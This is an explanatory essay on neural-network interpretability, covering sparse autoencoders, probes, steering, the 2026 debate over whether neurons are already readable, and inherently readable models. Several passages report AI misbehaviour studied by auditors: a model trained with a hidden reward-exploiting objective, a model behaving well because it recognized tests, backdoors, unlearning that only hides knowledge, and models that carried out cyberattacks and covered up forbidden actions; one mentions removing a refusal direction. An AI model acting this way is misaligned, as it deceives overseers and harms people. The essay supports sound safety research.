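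Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features, with these patterns:

car = (1, 0)

cat = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the results. An image of a car produces the activations (1, 0), which score 1 for "car" and −0.5 for "cat" and "tree". A relu turns the negative scores into zero, leaving only "car". If the image shows a car and a cat, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer detects both at half strength. If it shows all three, the patterns cancel and the layer detects nothing. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

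The first neuron in this example takes part in all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would find it baffling. However, such polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Two neurons could represent two features with the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

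### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, researchers need to find the directions before they can read anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* does this with a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations, x, at one layer.
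2. Calculate the strength of each candidate feature, fᵢ = relu(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a constant. There are usually many more candidates than neurons.
3. Rebuild the activations from the features, x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c, where dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i and c is a constant.
4. Adjust all these weights and constants by gradient descent to make |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ as small as possible.
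5. Look at the passages where each feature is strongest, give it a name, and test the name by strengthening or removing the feature.

The first term in step 4 penalizes inaccurate copies, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Both are necessary. In the example, the activations (1, 0) could come from "car" at strength 1. But because the three patterns cancel, they could also come from "car" at strength 2 with "cat" and "tree" at strength 1 each. Both copies are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the simple explanation and 4λ for the other.

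Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude and the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Such features are much easier to name than most neurons seemed to be. But autoencoders copy a network's activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing how features interact across layers requires several autoencoders at once, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda thought this was probably true, though he cautioned that the conversion into computing power is hard to get right.

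For alignment, what an autoencoder misses matters more than how much it misses. An auditor who reads only its copy of the network's activations can't see the missing part, which might include what the auditor is looking for.

### Linear models inside a network

Researchers who already know which concept they want can use a simpler tool, the *linear probe*. They collect activations from examples with and without the concept and fit a logistic regression:

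p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. This is the kind of model the pneumonia researchers chose for its readability, except that its inputs are a network's activations instead of facts about a patient. Such probes often work well, so at least some parts of an opaque network behave like a linear model over learned features. The network computes these features in a complicated way, but a weighted sum is enough to read them.

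Probes also have the weaknesses of linear models. They detect correlations, so a probe for lying might detect talk of money if most of the lies in its training data were about money. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe detects.

*Steering* provides a test of that. Researchers take a direction v and add a multiple of it to the activations while the network is running:

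x′ = x + αv

If a direction v in a network's activations represents a concept that the network uses, adding v to the activations should change the network's behaviour accordingly. A common way to find v is to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. Researchers can also test a direction by removing it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example: if a chat model's refusals depend on one direction, the model should comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse once that direction is removed.

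The best direction for reading a concept isn't always the best for changing it. In the brain-sensor example, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the right probe for the signal s has weights 1 and −1. But to raise s by 1, you would add (1, 0) to the readings. Adding (1, −1) would raise s by 2 and also lower d.

Some newer tools read many concepts at once. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, calculates how much a model's outputs would change if each activation in a layer changed slightly, and averages the results over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. It more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present this as an early result. The tool is still just one linear map per layer. A transformer as a whole is far from linear,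 so it's striking that one map can be useful across so many inputs.

### Audits of models with something to hide

These tools matter for alignment only if they reveal something people need to know. Sam Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025, in the Anthropic trial that Amodei described. Reward models are networks that score answers during training. The researchers taught a model about a long list of supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others. Its hidden objective was to do whatever would score highly according to what it had been taught about reward models.

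Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and searched the training data. Because the same teams had both the weights and the data, the trial can't show how much reading the network helped.

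Later tests have used other kinds of planted behaviour. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's pre-release audits could catch a model trained to commit overt sabotage. A model that hid its intentions would presumably be harder to catch. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of openly available models before and after extra training. Some of the models had backdoors, some had emergent misalignment, and some had picked up a trait from hidden signals in their training data, as in the experiment with number sequences. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This approach requires a copy of the model from before the extra training, which developers normally have but outsiders may not.

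Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model could therefore do badly on questions about hacking and still contain the answers.

The clearest example from a commercial model comes from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

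Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of success, because it applies only to evaluators who can only watch behaviour. Lindsey's team had to intervene inside the network, but they didn't need to understand much of it. It's hard to be sure, though, that such an intervention only removes the awareness and doesn't itself cause some of the bad behaviour.

The best direction in that case came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was also disappointed with autoencoders after spending much of 2024 on them. Classifiers built from a few readable features mostly did not work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. The team had expected them to, because it thought they would depend less on accidental patterns. Autoencoders also did poorly at helping models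 unlearn things. The team still considers them powerful for discovering the unexpected, including hidden goals, but recommends building a dataset instead when researchers already know what they are looking for.

Contrary to the prediction, readable inputs did not make the classifier more reliable on unfamiliar text. This matters for comparing transparent and opaque models because it's natural to assume that readability improves reliability in new situations.

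### The claim that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that most neurons had been readable all along. He had worked with Olah on some of the early research that convinced people otherwise. He calls his argument a working hypothesis and bases it on both image and language models.

Much of the early evidence came from an image classifier called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, which overloaded its later layers, and weak tools, which made the neurons look even less interpretable. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with more modern design features, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

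He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific cars. This differs from his account of superposition, on which a network that runs out of neurons should start to combine unrelated things.

Cammarata also reinterprets the original example of superposition, a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019. A neuron for cars appeared to spread its information over several neurons for dogs, and they concluded that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no published circuit that does what they thought this one did. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the famous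 cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Language models had looked even less readable. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

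Cammarata's new figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

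He attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training, a process he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things at random.

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each fragment of text, this model uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the experts, the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

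Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion text fragments. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

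Research outside Goodfire supports part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

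These results count against Christiano's expectation that many neurons would be complicated messes. But much depends on how we define a neuron's function, since the "John" neuron has two functions if we count people but only one if we count words.

### What the percentages measure

Critics mostly objected to the conclusions that people drew from the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also objected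 that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent measure different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts the neurons whose main function someone can name. Hilton's figure covers a model's inner workings as a whole, including how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Someone could know the main function of most neurons without understanding how the network reaches an answer, just as someone who knew every bank employee's job might not know why the bank had refused a particular loan.

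ARC also has an unusually demanding standard for understanding a network, since it wants explanations good enough to calculate how the network will behave. If Hilton had that standard in mind, a figure close to zero is unsurprising. Neither number is precise. Cammarata says his depends on how he treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and it's hard to say what 1 per cent of a network's workings would be.

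Understanding most individual neurons may still leave many computations partly unexplained. If people understood 97 per cent of neurons and a decision depended on 100 of them, the chance of understanding all 100 would be about 5 per cent, assuming the gaps were independent. The neurons they didn't understand might not matter much, but an auditor wouldn't know that in advance.

The number of neurons involved is much larger than 100. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep active for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, the figure in Goodfire's experiment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each fragment of text rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other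 three families of ordinary models tested, although by much less. So larger models may be cleaner, in that they need a smaller share of their neurons, and still give people far more to read.

Goodfire's figure of 92.2 per cent also excludes one expert that is active for every fragment of text. inneratom-ai calculates that, with this expert included, Goodfire's method keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

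Average loss can also hide rare failures. If a model misbehaved on one input in a million, removing the neurons responsible would hardly affect its average loss. A description could likewise predict a neuron's activity well on ordinary text but miss the single phrase that triggers a backdoor. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of test passages is therefore extremely important, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model must work out from the prompt itself. A good explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

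These measurements also cover only the neurons, not the attention heads that help determine what information reaches them. Cammarata himself cautions that the good news isn't a complete solution, and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

His strongest point may be practical. If neurons are usable units, researchers can study a network directly, without first training an autoencoder that loses part of it. Shone and Dunlap tested this by choosing neurons based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Working directly with neurons would make the tools cheaper and more faithful to the network, even if Hilton's figure is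 closer to what an auditor needs.

### Two teams change course

Before this dispute, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, had already dropped the complete reverse engineering of networks as its main goal. In December 2025, it announced that it had moved to what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*, which means working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

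One reason was disappointment with the progress of the more ambitious work, its own and other people's. Autoencoders still made significant errors, which showed no sign of going away. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may partly compensate, so it's hard to tell what the missing part did. Most existing methods also work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models reasoning at length and using tools in complicated environments.

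The team also had positive reasons. Models now show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognizing when they are being tested, and researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether a method finds it. The team takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five years, so it especially values work that could be useful by then. It doesn't think others should abandon reverse engineering, which it regards as one of several approaches that might work.

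The team now judges its methods by how well they do on specific tasks and tries the simplest method first. It recognizes that these tasks are only proxies. For example, a lie detector that caught only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and still miss real deception. People who design interpretability tools therefore also face the problem of choosing a good objective.

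A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change in Anthropic's team. The team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change took place over the previous year, so it wasn't simply a response to Cammarata's essay.

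Lindsey stresses the urgent need for the tools more than Google DeepMind does. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. Reading a model's text may therefore catch fewer problems, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude and other models have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what a model was representing internally when it acted.

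Both teams still do basic research. Anthropic studies how models think and generalize, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson were developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder (*Circuits Updates*). But the work both teams now put first doesn't depend on being able to read a whole network.

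## Whether readable models can do the same work

If a transparent model can do the same work as an opaque network, developers can use it instead of trying to interpret the network. This is already possible for some important decisions.

### Decisions based on tables of facts

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. She is writing about decisions such as whether to grant bail or how to treat a patient, where the data usually come as a table whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past arrests. She argues that once people have prepared such data carefully, logistic regression or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a deep network.

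One of her comparisons concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes in more than 130 pieces of information about a person. A program called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, and found three rules that do the same job:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
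3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

Otherwise, the model predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, its rates of false alarms and missed cases are similar to those of COMPAS. A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each entry on a form has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three.

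However, COMPAS isn't a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a simple model can match an elaborate one, but not that it can match a neural network. A 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, is better evidence. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would default, and then to explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize.

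Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data. In the pneumonia study, however, neural networks clearly outperformed logistic regression, so her claim holds often but not always.

### Why a simple model is often available

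Rudin's explanation depends on how many models fit the same data. Let e\* be the lowest error that any model achieves and ε the extra error that people would accept. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ e\* + ε

Data are always limited, so very different models can fit them about equally well. Cynthia Rudin argues that if the set of models that fit well is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She suspects that large sets are common because quite different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

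A large set of models doesn't have to contain a simple one, though. Rohin Shah compares expecting it to with expecting the NBA to have short players because it has so many players. The argument for a simple model is most convincing when the outcome depends heavily on unrecorded factors. Nobody can predict arrests very accurately from a criminal record, so a model with three rules can come close to the best possible score. A crude model falls further behind on tasks where a good model makes few mistakes. Shah cites an experiment on recognizing certain speech sounds, in which a neural network reached an AUC of about 0.95 and a small decision tree only about 0.75.

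### Features that nobody can list in advance

Language and images don't come as tables of meaningful facts, so the useful features have to be learned, and learning them is most of what a network does. A weighted sum of word counts gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Moving a cat slightly to the left in a photograph changes most of the pixels but not the correct label. In a long programming task, it might matter whether an early shortcut is causing the present error, and nobody could have defined a feature for that in advance.

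The last step of a language model is typically a linear model, which scores each possible next fragment of text by a weighted sum of the activations in the final layer. This doesn't make the whole model transparent, because a linear model is only as readable as its features. Lipton found this with features that people had engineered.

Rudin describes an image classifier that is partly readable. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images and adds up the weighted similarities. A person can see, for example, that it classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow partly because the head resembled another sparrow's head. Such classifiers have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on. But training also determines what counts as similar, and the matching pictures don't show whether the network compared shape, colour or something in the background.

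### Networks with most connections removed

Researchers have therefore tried to make the learned features themselves easier to read. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit affects many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI with most of the weights fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually allowed fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero.

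The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do the task with the rest of the network held at its average activity. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, using only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

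Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten fragments of text but only 0.05 over forty. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Long nested lists also fooled ordinary networks of similar ability. Reading the circuit had revealed a failure on inputs that nobody had yet tried, as supporters of readable models hope it can.

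If the total number of weights is fixed, making a network sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on this task, but only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method won't produce readable versions of the most capable models.

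Later work has done more to make weight-sparse models readable than to reduce the computing they need. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, which isn't true of ordinary networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists the same limit on size and need for extra computing.

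Limiting how many neurons are active, rather than how many connections they have, may make a model readable with less loss of performance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories. In each layer of their main model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons could pass on a signal. Given written descriptions of a sample of neurons, a language model could tell which passages activated them 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

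The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one to predict equally well. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the error was roughly

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M measures the width of the layers and K is the number of neurons that can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3 per cent, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. That is a modest price, but all the models had only five layers, and children's stories are easy text.

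### Language models built around named concepts

Another approach is to decide in advance what some of the features will mean. A model with a *concept bottleneck* calculates how strongly each concept on a named list is present, then bases its answer on those values. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that the listed concepts don't capture.

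The company Guide Labs has built a large language model with a looser bottleneck. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe this model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. An automated system labelled over a trillion fragments of training text with these concepts. The model's score for each possible next fragment, y, is

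score(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + r · W(y)

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned, and r is the remainder. W(y) is a list of weights for y. The score is an exact sum, so a person can see how much each concept added to it. An ordinary transformer still calculates how strongly each concept is present, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

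They report that 89 per cent of the score's total magnitude comes from concepts, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. Suppose "football" adds 2 to the score for the word "goal", an unnamed concept adds 1.5, and the remainder adds 0.5. Concepts then account for 87.5 per cent of the score, but the named concept accounts for only 50 per cent. The finished model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones for each fragment.

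The concepts' names can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The sum would correctly show how much the concept mattered, but a reader looking for gender bias might overlook it because of its label.

The evidence is mixed on how much the bottleneck hurts performance. In smaller models trained with and without it, Madsen and colleagues found a small loss that didn't grow with model size. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 per cent on a partly different set of tests, and the three best of five comparable models scored above 50. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so the bottleneck may account for only part of the gap.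 All of these models are far less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

### What competition does to a readable system

Readable systems also have to be affordable. Daniel Filan, who works on mechanistic transparency, hopes to train networks that divide into modules, so that developers can understand one module at a time. Shah objected that even if this research went perfectly, and the effort of understanding a network grew only in proportion to its size, an understandable system might cost a hundred times as much as an opaque one.

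Shah admitted that he had made up the figure of 100, but his estimate from past work was much higher. Training a well-known kind of image classifier cost about $50, and researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Including the cost of collecting data might divide this ratio by ten, and including researchers' time and trial runs might then halve it twice, still leaving it above 1,000. Filan replied that later networks should be cheaper to understand because researchers now know more about what to look for, but he agreed that a hundredfold cost was probably too high.

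If transparency made training a hundred times as expensive, a developer with a fixed budget could afford only a hundredth as much of it. Its model would be weaker, and most customers would probably choose a competitor's. Shah suggested that governments could forbid very large systems unless their developers understood them mechanistically, and that cheaper methods would make such a law easier to accept. Filan doubted that small savings would help if the total cost stayed prohibitive. Shah still wanted more people to work on transparency, although he thought other ways of preventing a catastrophe were more plausible.

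Companies can have a commercial reason to prefer an opaque model even when a readable one is just as accurate. Rudin points out that a company can charge for each use of a secret formula but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can apply. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model does equally well. Such a ban could work for bail or credit, but it wouldn't restrict leading language models, because no readable model matches them.

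Goodfire's plan to control what ordinary networks learn might avoid having to choose between readable and opaque models. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes training text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. A network would normally learn both the maths and the style, but its developers might want only the maths. Blocking the internal direction for pirate talk fails, because the network learns another way to represent the style. Goodfire thinks other methods can work with the training process instead of against it. This might take far fewer resources than building a readable network, but most of the network would remain unread.

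### Cheap AI research labour

Shah's estimate is almost entirely salaries, so cheap AI labour could lower it greatly. If AI agents did the same work for a thousandth of the price, the $2.5 million would fall to $2,500, or 50 times the cost of training. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they explained in detail, and they think more complicated circuits may require automation. Rudin notes that readable models take time and expertise to build. AI agents could extend her approach to more problems by testing thousands of meaningful features that no analyst would have time to test.

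Cheap labour wouldn't directly reduce the computing that sparse networks need, though AI researchers might find better ways to train them. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for improvement, but they expect sparse networks to remain less efficient even on specially designed chips, which would need extra space for wiring. Cheap labour would also help companies build better opaque models, so readable ones might not catch up.

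People would also need a way to check the agents' explanations, especially if the agents were themselves opaque. They could do this without repeating all the work, because a good explanation predicts how a network will behave on inputs nobody has tried yet. For example, if an agent reported that a network counts brackets by averaging, a person could give the network a very long list and see whether it made the mistake the explanation predicts.
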